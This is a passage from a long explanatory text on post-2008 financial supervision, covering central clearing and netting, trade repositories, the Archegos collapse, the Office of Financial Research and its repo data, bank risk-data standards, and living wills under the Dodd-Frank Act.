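If the fund runs out, the clearing house can call on the surviving members for more, usually up to a limit. After that, many clearing houses may reduce the payments they owe to members whose contracts have gained.

Central clearing had already worked in a major bank failure before the G20 leaders adopted it. When Lehman failed, the London clearing house LCH held about $9 trillion of the bank's interest rate swaps, in more than 66,000 contracts. LCH sold them to other members within about three weeks, using only around a third of the margin Lehman had deposited, and nobody else lost money on them. Lehman's administrators took years to settle the derivatives it had not cleared.

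### Netting a circle of debts

Clearing also reduces the total amount firms owe. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 90. No two of these firms owe each other, so no pair can cancel debts privately, and the total is 290. With a clearing house in the middle, each firm has a single balance with it. A owes 10, B owes nothing, and C is owed 10.

| Firm | Owes | Is owed | Balance with the clearing house |
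|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | pays 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 100 | receives 10 |

The 290 becomes 10 owed by A and 10 due to C.

If A fails and can pay nobody, then without clearing B loses 100 and may be unable to pay C. C could then lose 100 as well, while still owing 90 to A's administrators. To predict this, an official would have to know about all three contracts and how much capital B had. With clearing, the most anyone can lose is 10, and A's margin should cover it. The official then needs to know only whether the clearing house has collected enough margin, not who traded with whom. That is much easier to judge, though a mistake would be costly.

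### When clearing increases exposure

Two firms that trade several kinds of derivative with each other already net their debts, and clearing only one kind removes it from that netting. Suppose A owes B 100 on interest rate swaps, and B owes A 80 on credit default swaps. If A fails, B can normally set one debt against the other, so it has 20 at risk. If the firms clear only the credit default swaps, B must pay the clearing house the full 80 and has nothing to offset its claim of 100 on A. Its exposure to A rises from 20 to 100.

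Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when this loss outweighs the gain. In the simplest version of their model, N dealers trade K classes of derivative with one another. Each pair of dealers has a random balance in each class, independent of the others and with the same typical size. Random balances partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number.

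Without clearing, a dealer's exposure to each of its N − 1 partners is proportional to √K, which makes (N − 1)√K altogether. If one class moves to a clearing house, its exposure to its partners falls to (N − 1)√(K − 1), but it also has a new exposure of √(N − 1) to the clearing house. The total goes down only if

K < N² ÷ (4(N − 1))

With ten dealers, the right-hand side is about 2.8, so clearing one class reduces exposure if the dealers trade two classes and increases it if they trade three or more. The figures below are calculated with the same formulas for ten dealers and four classes.

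| Arrangement | Exposure of each dealer (relative units) |
|---|---|
| No clearing | 18.0 |
| One class goes through a clearing house | 18.6 |
| Each class has its own clearing house | 12.0 |
| All four classes share one clearing house | 6.0 |

Duffie and Zhu show that clearing the same contracts through several clearing houses leaves more exposure than clearing them through one. A single clearing house nets the most, but it also puts every contract in the hands of one firm, which is awkward for a supervisor.

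The harm in the second row is small, about 3%, and the model counts exposures before collateral. Clearing houses usually demand more collateral than dealers used to ask of one another, which could easily offset the harm. The model also treats all classes as equally large, whereas interest rate contracts make up 79% of the real market, and clearing them cancels a great deal of exposure. The result is a better argument against clearing credit default swaps on their own, as regulators were proposing when the two economists wrote the paper.

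Real markets are also less evenly connected than the model. A few large banks are at the centre of most trading. Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter (2025), in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*, estimate that ten of them hold almost 60% of outstanding currency derivatives, and that interest rate contracts are only slightly less concentrated. Rodney Garratt and Peter Zimmerman studied networks of this shape in a New York Fed staff paper, summarised in FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*. They found that a clearing house is unlikely to reduce average exposures when a few dealers connect everyone else, although it can make exposures less variable. Clearing may still be worthwhile if supervisors worry more about rare, extreme losses than about average exposures.

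### How much of the market goes through clearing houses

Clearing houses now stand behind most interest rate and credit derivatives. These are the latest figures, as ISDA reports them from BIS data:

| End of 2025 | Interest rate derivatives | Credit default swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | $669.5 trillion | $11.0 trillion |
| Amount with clearing houses | $527.3 trillion | $7.7 trillion |
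| Clearing houses' share | 78.8% | 70.2% |
| Estimated minimum share of trades cleared | 64.9% | 54.0% |

The last two rows differ because clearing turns one contract into two. Suppose dealers make trades worth 100 with one another and clear 65 of that. The cleared trades become contracts worth 130 with the clearing house, while the other 35 stay between dealers, so cleared contracts make up 79% of the new total of 165. The minimum corrects for this double counting. The true share is probably higher than the minimum, because many trades start out with a clearing house and are not double-counted.

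Currency derivatives are the main exception to central clearing. Their notional amount is $148.7 trillion, of which dealers clear only a small fraction. In most of these contracts the two sides exchange the full amount, so a clearing house would have to guarantee very large payments. Banks also have separate systems that ensure neither side pays without being paid.

From 2016, regulators phased in margin rules for derivatives that are not centrally cleared, starting with the largest dealers. ISDA found that leading firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against these contracts at the end of 2025. Of this, $524.7 billion was initial margin, more than the $423.5 billion that the main clearing houses required for interest rate and credit derivatives. Uncleared contracts need larger deposits because they offset one another less and are harder to replace.

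These rules deal with AIG's problem more directly than clearing does. Darrell Duffie pointed out in 2009 that most of AIG's credit default swaps were not standardized enough for any clearing house to accept, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work* reports. A clearing house must be able to price a contract every day and sell it quickly, and nobody could do either with insurance on complex mortgage securities in 2008. But daily variation margin payments would have forced AIG to face its losses as they grew, and it would probably have had to stop selling the swaps much earlier.

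### What supervisors can see

A clearing house has a record of every position its members hold with it, and its supervisor can ask for the details. Avdjiev and colleagues write that interest rate derivatives have also become more visible to the public because clearing houses publish a lot of information, while currency derivatives remain harder to follow. They give the example of investors who borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets in other currencies. The sudden unwinding of these trades disrupted markets in August 2024, but official statistics had given only a rough idea of their size because investors mostly used derivatives.

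Clearing covers only part of the market. At the end of June 2024, a record 26.2% of over-the-counter derivatives by notional amount were contracts between a dealer and a customer such as a hedge fund, an insurer or a company, according to the Risk.net article *Record share of OTC trades eschews interdealer, CCP channels*. Only trade repositories could show a supervisor what one such customer owes to several dealers.

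The repositories worked poorly at first. American dealers started reporting swaps at the end of 2012. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most American swaps, said that his staff could not find the London Whale's trades in the files, even though the press had already widely reported them. Firms had filled in the same fields in different ways, and each repository kept its data in its own format, so the staff could not add up the trades.

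From 2014, both sides of a trade in Europe had to report it, which should have let regulators check the two reports against each other. But matching them required a shared identifier, which firms often failed to agree on, and for years regulators could not match a large share of the reports. Sharing data across borders was also difficult, because the Dodd-Frank Act required foreign authorities to promise to cover legal costs before they could see American repository data, and many would not or could not agree. Congress dropped the condition only at the end of 2015.

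Regulators have since rewritten the rules to require common formats and identifiers, in the United States from 2022 and in the EU in 2024. Public evidence about the results is thin. In Canada, the Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC publishes 2025 Report on Canadian OTC Derivatives* (2026) announced that new rules and compliance reviews had "materially improved data quality" and corrected inaccurate figures for outstanding positions, average trade size and the number of new trades. Reporting in Ontario began in 2014, so for about a decade the regulator could not be sure of even basic figures such as the size of positions.

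Even the world total is partly an estimate. According to the BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), 65 large dealers report every six months, while other dealers report only every three years and the BIS estimates their figures in between. These smaller dealers accounted for 11% of the notional amount in June 2025 but 33% of the market value, which is closer to what firms stand to lose.

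### Archegos

In March 2021 a single bank customer, Archegos Capital Management, showed how much supervisors could still miss. Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and invested his own money. It made most of its bets through equity swaps, in which a bank pays the customer any gain on a share and the customer pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so it appears as the shareholder even though the customer bears the gains and losses.

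Archegos held swaps on the same few companies with several banks, and each bank saw only its own swaps. American prosecutors later said its positions peaked at about $160 billion, backed by roughly $36 billion of its own money. In the week of 22 March the shares fell sharply, especially those of the media company ViacomCBS. Archegos could not pay what it owed, and the banks were left holding large blocks of the same shares. The banks that sold first lost little or nothing, while the others sold as prices were falling.

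| Bank | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | $0.9 billion |

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board after more than 80 interviews, describes how the bank came to lose more on Archegos than any other bank. Until 2019, Credit Suisse asked Archegos for initial margin of about 20% on its swaps. It cut the rate to 7.5% after Archegos complained that another bank charged less.

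The margin was also fixed in dollars for the life of the swap, typically two years, so it covered a smaller percentage of Archegos's position as the shares rose, leaving the bank less protected. If the shares behind a $100 million swap with a $7.5 million deposit double in price, the deposit covers only 3.75% of the position, and a 10% fall then costs $20 million.

Credit Suisse had the right to raise Archegos's margin or end the swaps on any day. It could also demand more margin when a holding grew too large compared with daily trading in the share. This happened regularly, but the bank never made the demand, apparently for fear of losing the client. Its credit analysts had noted poor risk management and a risk of fraud at Archegos, and Hwang's earlier fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. The analysts still raised Archegos's credit rating as its assets grew. In November 2019, after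 those assets had fallen by 40%, they recommended more than doubling one of its exposure limits.

The inquiry found no fraud inside Credit Suisse and no missing risk system. The bank's systems had flagged repeated, large limit breaches, but staff ignored them. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reported that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse. Senior managers learned how large the exposure was only when Archegos fell, according to *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss...* (Hetzner, 2021). An examiner who questioned them before then would have heard nothing alarming, as at Citigroup in 2007.

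No supervisor had added up Archegos's swaps either. The United States did not require firms to report swaps on individual shares until November 2021, eight months after the collapse and more than eleven years after the Dodd-Frank Act. As a family office, Archegos was also exempt from the reports that large hedge funds file. Europe did have swap reports, and in 2022 the EU's markets regulator used them to reconstruct part of the build-up, but by then it knew which name to look for. British and American supervisors later criticised how Credit Suisse had run the business and how little it had overseen the risk it booked in London, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an opinion article on Risk.net.

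No bank knew Archegos's total positions across banks. Hwang's staff had misled them about what Archegos held elsewhere, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. Credit Suisse had plenty of data and did nothing, so more data would probably not have changed its behavior. But a supervisor with the total would have seen that several banks would have to sell the same shares at the same time, whatever their separate risk reports showed.

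A simple margin requirement might have helped even without that knowledge. The international margin rules for derivatives that are not centrally cleared include a standard initial margin of 15% for equity contracts, twice what Credit Suisse was charging Archegos, but in March 2021 they did not yet apply to a firm of Archegos's size.

### The risk inside the clearing house

Clearing has concentrated the risk in a few clearing houses. LCH cleared $77.9 trillion of one common type of dollar interest rate swap in the first quarter of 2026, against $3.46 trillion at its American rival CME, according to Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share*. That is about 96% of the two firms' total. In similar euro swaps, the German clearing house Eurex had 5.5% of the market, even after the EU began requiring banks to keep active accounts inside the Union. Duffie and Zhu's result helps explain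 why banks resist moving, because splitting contracts between two clearing houses reduces netting and so requires banks to post more margin.

Mark Roe (2013), a professor at Harvard Law School, argued that clearing houses would be too big to fail and hard to regulate, and that their members would have less incentive to limit risk than the public would want them to have. He thought it uncertain whether clearing reduced systemic risk.

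In 2018, Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts with his own money, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing, a small clearing house in Stockholm where he was a direct member. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened by about 17 times its usual daily change, and he could not meet the margin call. Nasdaq auctioned his contracts to a handful of members, and the loss exceeded everything he had deposited by €114 million.

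Nasdaq then covered the losses in the order its rules set, with €7 million from its own capital and the other €107 million from the default fund, about two-thirds of what the fund held. The other members, who had no part in his bet, had to refill the fund within days. In 2021 the Swedish supervisor fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for its failings.

The case can support either side. Everyone with winning trades got paid, and the trouble did not spread. But one person's bet on electricity used up most of the shared fund because the margin model underestimated how far the price gap could move. Clearing house supervisors have the same problem with margin models that bank supervisors have with loan models. A margin model is based on few extreme days, and nobody can tell that the deposits were too small until someone defaults.

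Raising margin after markets turn volatile can also leave a clearing member short of cash overnight, as nervous lenders did to Bear Stearns. In March 2020, when the pandemic struck, clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion in a few weeks, when cash was scarce.

### A simpler web

Richard Squire, a law professor, points out that clearing also makes a failed firm's bankruptcy smaller and simpler. The clearing house settles the firm's cleared contracts separately, so the trustee can pay the remaining creditors sooner. Parkinson would not have needed a list of Lehman's counterparties for any contract that LCH held, and LCH succeeded with those swaps although no official understood Lehman any better.

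For most interest rate and credit derivatives, clearing replaced the web of debts with a simpler one. This mainly limits the gap in supervisors' knowledge, although they can also see more than they could in 2008. Trade repositories are meant to close the gap by mapping the contracts that remain private, but they have made less progress. They did not help supervisors spot Archegos in 2021, and although their data has improved since, it has not yet faced a comparable test. The safety of the cleared market depends on whether a few clearing houses have set their margins high enough, and an error at LCH would affect nearly all the big dealers on the same day.

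## The Office of Financial Research and the quality of banks' data

Trade repositories cover only derivatives, and the lack of common identifiers hampered them for years. Lehman and Bear Stearns depended on short-term loans that no public agency recorded in detail. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress therefore created the Office of Financial Research to collect and standardize financial data of any kind.

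The Office of Financial Research is part of the Treasury. It mainly serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal and state regulators and an insurance expert, chaired by the Treasury secretary. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, Congress created the office because senior officials had found during the crisis that they lacked information, particularly about firms outside traditional banking. The office collects data, sets standards and does research, and the agencies on the Council decide what to do with the results. It cannot give banks orders.

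The law lets the office collect data from any American financial institution on the Council's behalf, as Kutler (2026) points out in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*. No single supervisor has as wide a reach. The office must first check whether another regulator already holds the information. If a company refuses to supply data, the director can issue a subpoena after stating in writing why the office needs the data, and a court can enforce it. The office can also write rules on what firms report and in what format.

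The largest bank holding companies fund the Office of Financial Research through fees, as would any other firm that the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated as a threat to the financial system. Congress does not vote on the budget each year, but the director reports to the Treasury secretary, and the office has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022.

### One code for every firm

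A large financial group can contain thousands of legally separate companies, and before the crisis each bank recorded its customers under whatever names and codes it liked. Suppose one investment fund owes money to three banks:

| Lender | Customer's name in the lender's records | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | Harbour Master Fund LP | 40 |
| Bank 2 | Harbour Mstr Fd | 35 |
| Bank 3 | HMF (Cayman) | 25 |

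A computer that sorts these loans by name lists three customers, none owing more than 40, but a supervisor needs to know that all three are the same customer, who owes 100.

The legal entity identifier solves this with a code of 20 letters and digits that is unique to one legal entity. The last two digits are calculated from the rest, so a computer can catch most typing errors. A company applies to an approved issuer, which checks its name, address and registration against official records and publishes them for anyone to use. The Office of Financial Research began promoting the idea in 2010, the G20 leaders backed it in 2012, and a Swiss foundation now runs the system under a committee of regulators. By the end of September 2025, issuers had issued 3.08 million codes worldwide, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan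 and Report FY 2027*.

Firms take out codes mainly because regulators require them. American swap reports must include them, and since 2018 EU rules have barred investment firms from trading for corporate clients that lack one. Since 2017, companies have also had to name the parent whose consolidated accounts include theirs, which lets a supervisor add up what a whole group owes. Officials handling a failure like Lehman's would now at least have a public list of subsidiaries to start from.

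The list is incomplete, though. Companies may omit their parent in some circumstances, such as when local law forbids disclosure. Many firms let their codes lapse each year, so their records can go out of date. Two funds with the same manager may not appear in anyone's consolidated accounts, in which case the system would not link them, even if they were likely to sell the same assets on the same day.

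A common code also helps only with debts that somebody reports. It could not have exposed Archegos to American supervisors, because nobody had to report its share swaps. Supervisors depend on other agencies to put the code into their reporting rules, and that work has slowed. The office counted seven times that regulators wrote financial data standards into rules in fiscal 2024, and none in fiscal 2025. It attributes the drop to the administration's policy of deregulation.

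### Repos that nobody recorded

The lender in a repo usually hands over a little less cash than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a 2% haircut, a hedge fund needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of bonds. With no haircut it needs none, so it can build up very large positions.

American firms make these loans through three channels. The sizes below are daily averages for the third quarter of 2025, from the Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025), which estimates the whole market at about $12.6 trillion.

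| How firms arrange the repo | Amount outstanding | Detailed data begin |
|---|---|---|
| Through a clearing house | $4.4 trillion | 2018 |
| Through Bank of New York Mellon, which handles the cash and securities for both sides | $3.1 trillion | 2015 |
| Privately, between two firms | $5.0 trillion | December 2024 |

The largest part of the repo market was the last to become visible to supervisors. Under a 2024 rule, firms with more than $10 billion of outstanding private repo borrowing must report each deal. The Office of Financial Research (2024) expected 40 firms to account for over 90% of this part of the market. Securities dealers started reporting in December 2024, and other financial firms started in July 2025, after the office extended their deadline.

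The Risk.net headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected* probably overstates how much the size of the private market surprised regulators. The Federal Reserve had already estimated this part of the market at $4.6 trillion, and the office's figure for the total was only about $700 billion above earlier estimates. Officials had been able to work out the rough size from balance sheets, but they could not see who was lending to whom, at what rate, for how long and against which securities. The new reports contain all of that.

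The headline total overstates how much firms depend on one another, because $2.1 trillion of all repos are between companies in the same group, according to Risk.net's *Affiliate repo accounts for sixth of US market*. These loans carry much smaller haircuts, and a group that moves cash between its own subsidiaries is not relying on an outside lender who might refuse to renew. About a quarter of private repos, or $1.3 trillion, are in foreign currencies, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Cross-Border Repo Market* (2026), so trouble abroad could reach American firms through them. Treasury securities back 62% of private repos, compared with 89% of cleared ones.

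Haircuts are probably the most useful part of the data for supervisors, who can use zero haircuts to decide where to look first. In a 2022 pilot with nine dealers, the office found that lenders asked for no haircut on most private repos against Treasuries. A zero haircut is not always reckless, because some customers had other positions with the same dealer that offset the risk.

With these records, a supervisor in the summer of 2008 could have seen how much borrowing Lehman had to renew the next day and which lenders it depended on, without asking the firm. Frequent reports are also harder to manipulate than quarterly accounts. Lehman's bankruptcy examiner found that in 2008 the firm removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of each quarter by accounting for repos as sales of the securities. But Lehman ran those deals through its London arm, so an American data collection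 might have missed them.

The private repo market will probably shrink because the SEC has ordered dealers to send most Treasury repos through clearing houses by June 2027, a deadline it postponed in 2025. Crane Data quotes an Office of Financial Research estimate that about $1.5 trillion may move to clearing houses, which would leave most of the private market outside them.

### Do banks know their own positions?

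The quality of repo reports, like that of stress test data, depends on the records that banks keep. In the crisis, many banks could not quickly add up their exposure to a single firm. A bank with subsidiaries in a dozen countries might have loans to Lehman in one computer system, swaps in another and repos in a third, and its staff had to add them up by hand.

In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with a set of principles on risk data, which bankers call BCBS 239 after their number in the Committee's publications. Eleven of them apply to banks. They make the board responsible for the bank's data. The bank must be able to produce accurate and complete figures for the whole group, fast enough to be useful in a crisis, and to answer questions that nobody has asked before. Its reports must reach the people who make the decisions. The Committee gave the largest global banks until January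 2016 to comply.

Most of them are still not there. This is the number that supervisors judged to comply fully with every principle:

| When supervisors assessed the banks | Global banks in full compliance |
|---|---|
| Just after the 2016 deadline | 1 |
| End of 2017 | 3 |
| End of 2018 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 of 31 |

The first count comes from Investment Executive, the second from Risk.net's *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, and the third from the Basel Committee. The latest count is in Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023).

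Counts of fully compliant banks make the banks look worse than their grades do. Supervisors grade each principle from 1 to 4, where 3 means "largely compliant", and PwC's *BCBS veröffentlicht 7. Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung von BCBS 239* (2023) reports an average of 3.17 for 2022. A bank with ten 4s and one 3 does not count as fully compliant. Supervisors also became stricter as they learned what full compliance involves, which may explain why three banks were rated fully compliant at the end of 2017 and none a year later.

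Banks' average grade was 3.14 in 2019, and they made almost no progress over the next three years. Their marks for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports fell. Stricter marking may explain part of this, but timeliness and accuracy matter most when a counterparty is failing.

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, gives no new count but describes banks that still have difficulty tracing a figure in a report to its source, often because their computer systems are old and do not connect. Some also struggle to produce a one-off report in a crisis or when a supervisor asks for one, which is the kind of report Parkinson needed from Lehman. The Committee suggests that banks practise producing such reports in calm times.

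Banks have had little to fear from missing the deadline, because the Basel Committee cannot enforce its own standards. The Committee (2023) urged supervisors to take more forceful measures, and PwC's examples of these include extra capital requirements, limits on payouts to shareholders, and fines. American supervisors had already tried fines. Citigroup failed the Federal Reserve's capital planning review in 2014, and the OCC fined it $400 million in 2020, partly for poor data management. In 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined it another $136 million because it had made too little progress.

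Repo data are probably more reliable than a bank's figure for its total exposure to a customer. The lender and borrower in each repo both keep a record, and cash changes hands, so an error soon causes a dispute. Nobody outside the bank has a second record of its group-wide exposure to check the figure against.

### What supervisors did with the office's work

The New York Fed relies partly on the office's data to calculate SOFR, the interest rate that replaced the discredited Libor benchmark in loans and derivatives. The SEC cited the office's research on repos when it wrote its clearing rule.

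It is much harder to find a supervisor that treated a bank differently because of something the office discovered. Greg Feldberg, a former official at the office now at Yale, defended it in 2025 in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*. He had good reason to name such a case, but he describes research and warnings and no supervisory decision that changed as a result. Supervisors keep most of their dealings with banks confidential, so there may be cases the public does not know about. The office's performance measures do not settle the question, because they record whether it answered the Council's requests on time, which it always did, but not whether anyone used the answers.

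Feldberg's best example of a warning is the Treasury basis trade. A hedge fund buys a Treasury bond, sells a futures contract on the same bond at a slightly higher price, and borrows nearly all the money in the repo market. The profit on each bond is tiny, so the fund trades on an enormous scale, and it may have to sell quickly if lenders raise haircuts. The office's researchers pointed to the trade long before March 2020, when investors rushed for cash and the Treasury market seized up, but nobody had acted to limit it. The office's later research concluded that the trade was not the largest cause of the trouble, so the warning was useful but did not predict what happened.

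In an earlier attempt to influence the Council, the office wrote it a report in 2013 on the risks that large fund managers might pose. The report could have led to stricter supervision of some of them, but the industry attacked its data and reasoning, and the following year the Council turned its attention from individual managers to their activities and products.

### The cuts

Republicans in Congress have tried to close the office several times. The House voted to abolish it in 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In 2025 the House included a provision in a large budget bill that would have left the office with very little money, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled it out on procedural grounds. The Treasury then made its own cuts to the office.

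| Fiscal year (October to September) | Full-time staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The staff numbers are averages for the year, so they don't show how fast people left. The office shrank from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 at the end of September, mostly because staff accepted offers to resign on paid leave. The data centre, which handles the collections, goes from 29 people in 2025 to 10 in 2026, and research goes from 40 to 24.

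Spending falls more slowly because the 2026 budget includes severance pay and other costs of the layoffs. The end of those one-off costs accounts for nearly all of the $23.5 million drop in 2027, so the drop is not a second round of cuts.

The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* says the office aims to buy less data and fewer services and to meet the "minimum statutory requirements". The office has also shut down a shared computing platform that it opened in 2023, where staff from the Council's agencies could analyse the same data together. Of all the cuts, this one is the most closely related to the failures of 2008, when the Federal Reserve and the SEC withheld their analyses of Lehman from each other.

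### The arguments over the office

Supporters of the cuts say the office duplicates the work of others. That is partly true of its research, since the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board all publish regular reports on financial risks, and the SEC has its own risk analysts. But no other agency had the office's data on private repos. Cruz also complained that nobody oversees the fees the office charges. The complaint has some merit, because Congress does not approve the office's budget, although the Treasury can cut it, as it has just done.

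Opponents have also accused the office of collecting too much data, exceeding its authority and exposing firms' private data to hackers. The concern about hackers is reasonable because a database of who lends to whom is an obvious target, though Kutler reports that the office has never had a data breach. Cutting the technology staff from 68 to 22 seems unlikely to make the data safer.

Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* notes that banks pay the fees, so the cuts save the banks money and do not reduce the federal deficit.

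More than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, wrote to Congress in June 2025 to defend the office. Its defenders mostly argue that without it the country would lose an early warning of the next crisis. Feldberg, who signed the letter, worries about private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, and about stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. Both are growing fast and are largely outside the banks.

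The early-warning argument is weaker than it sounds, because supervisors seem to have done little with the office's past warnings. Feldberg himself says that the office and the Federal Reserve did not have enough data to understand private credit even before the cuts. The case for the office as a collector of data is stronger, because it can require reports from firms that no bank supervisor oversees, and it did not finish doing so for private repos until 2025.

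### Since the layoffs

On 2 March 2026 the Treasury told the remaining staff, about 100 people, that it would abolish many of their jobs. The layoffs were due by 15 May, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks*, and the target was 70 employees. Current and former employees told Government Executive that the data team was by then down to a few people. In January Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to guarantee the office a minimum budget and staff.

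The office is still working. On 28 May it published a study of repos within groups, based on the new private-repo data (Office of Financial Research, 2026). The Treasury does not appear to have announced how many people still work there.

The office has shrunk before, from 210 employees to 152 in fiscal 2018, and then by another 40 positions. It did not start collecting data on private repos until it had begun to grow again. A small team can probably keep an existing collection running, since the firms already send their reports, but starting a new one takes years of negotiation with the industry and other regulators. Officials say they lack data on private credit, which would require a new collection.

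## Living wills

Even with better data, officials would not have known how to close Lehman, and Patrick Parkinson's plan for doing so came too late. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to write their own plans, commonly called living wills, while they are healthy. Each bank must periodically send the Federal Reserve and the FDIC a plan for its "rapid and orderly resolution" under the ordinary bankruptcy code. The rules define that as a bankruptcy that takes a reasonable time and does not seriously endanger American financial stability.

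At first, every bank with at least $50 billion of assets had to file each year. A 2018 law and a 2019 rule reduced both the number of banks and the frequency. These are the current groups, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress:

| Who files | Number | How often | What they file |
|---|---|---|---|
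| The largest American banks | 8 | Every two years | A full plan and a shorter "targeted" plan in turn |
| Other large American and foreign banks | 16 | Every three years | The same |
| Foreign banks with smaller American businesses | 55 | Every three years | Mostly changes since the last plan |

### What a plan contains

A living will lists the group's important legal entities, what they do for one another, and which court or authority would take charge of each if it failed. Lehman had no such plan, and insolvency officials in many countries ended up in charge of different parts of the firm.

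The bank also describes its critical operations, those whose failure would threaten American financial stability, such as settling government bond trades for other firms. The plan must show which staff, buildings and computer systems each operation needs and which company in the group controls them. Otherwise a subsidiary could formally stay open but lose its computers because they belonged to a group company that had gone bankrupt.

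The funding estimates are the most technical part of the plan. The bank estimates how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need from the day the parent company files for bankruptcy until markets calm down, assuming that some customers and lenders leave. It compares these needs with what the subsidiary already holds and what the parent could send. The rest explains the strategy for winding down the group.

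### Only the parent company fails

The eight largest American banks all use a strategy called single point of entry, in which only one company in the group enters bankruptcy. That company is the parent, which takes no deposits. It raises money by selling shares and long-term bonds, and passes most of it to the subsidiaries that do the banking. The strategy has five steps:

1. Losses in a subsidiary push the group's capital or cash below a level that the bank has fixed in advance.
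2. The parent sends its spare money to the subsidiaries, as a contract obliges it to do, and cancels debts they owe it.
3. The parent files for bankruptcy, and a new company takes over its shares in the subsidiaries for the benefit of its creditors.
4. The subsidiaries stay open and keep paying their depositors and trading partners.
5. Over months or years, the new company sells or closes parts of the group. The parent's bondholders are first in line for the proceeds, and its shareholders probably get nothing.

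Suppose the parent has raised 10 from shareholders and 10 from bondholders. It has invested 8 in its bank as equity, lent the bank another 8 and kept 4 in cash. The bank also owes 84 to depositors and other outsiders. Then the bank loses 12.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the parent's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's assets | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 84 | 84 | 84 |
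| Owed to the parent | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The bank's equity | 8 | −4 | 8 |

The bank has 8 of equity again, and its depositors have lost nothing. The parent now owns only a bank worth 8, so its shareholders lose everything and its bondholders, who lent 10, lose 2.

This works even if nobody knows where the losses came from. In the example, the outsiders are safe until losses exceed 20, whether the cause is mortgages, derivatives or fraud, although the bank would need some equity left to keep its customers. The bonds matter so much that the Federal Reserve has required the parents of the largest groups to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt since 2019. The agencies have found no weakness in the capital part of any plan since 2015, and Federal Reserve officials partly credit that rule (GAO).

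The timing does depend on knowledge. If a subsidiary has overvalued its assets, as bankers thought Lehman had, the group will reach its trigger too late and the parent may have little left to send. The trigger also depends on the bank's own estimates of its needs in failure. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC as Comptroller of the Currency, used to check the models behind these estimates for banks. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he says the models rely heavily on assumptions and lack the rigour of other financial models.

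A living will also needs other people's cooperation to work. Lehman's trading partners could end their derivatives contracts when its parent went bankrupt, and most of them did. Regulators have since made the largest banks rewrite these contracts so that partners generally can't end them while the subsidiary keeps paying. Foreign supervisors would have to let the local subsidiaries stay open, and depositors would have to believe that a bank with a bankrupt parent was safe.

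Most of the 16 banks in the second group plan for several failures at once. Under their plans, the parent goes to a bankruptcy court, the FDIC takes over the insured bank, and other subsidiaries go through their own procedures. If a bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, the Treasury secretary can instead hand the parent to the FDIC under a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The FDIC expects to use single point of entry in that case too, and it could borrow from the Treasury to supply the subsidiaries with cash, which a bankruptcy court cannot do. No Treasury secretary has used this power, and banks may not count on it in their living wills.

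### How the agencies grade a plan

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC sort the weaknesses they find into two grades:

| | Deficiency | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Could make the plan unworkable | Raises doubts about whether the plan would work |
| Usual deadline for fixing it | 90 days | The next plan |
| If the bank does not fix it | Stricter requirements or limits on its business, and after two years the agencies can order it to sell parts of itself | It may become a deficiency |

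If the two agencies disagree on a grade, the milder finding stands. GAO found seven cases in which only one agency considered a weakness a deficiency. The agencies have never ordered a bank to sell anything under this law.

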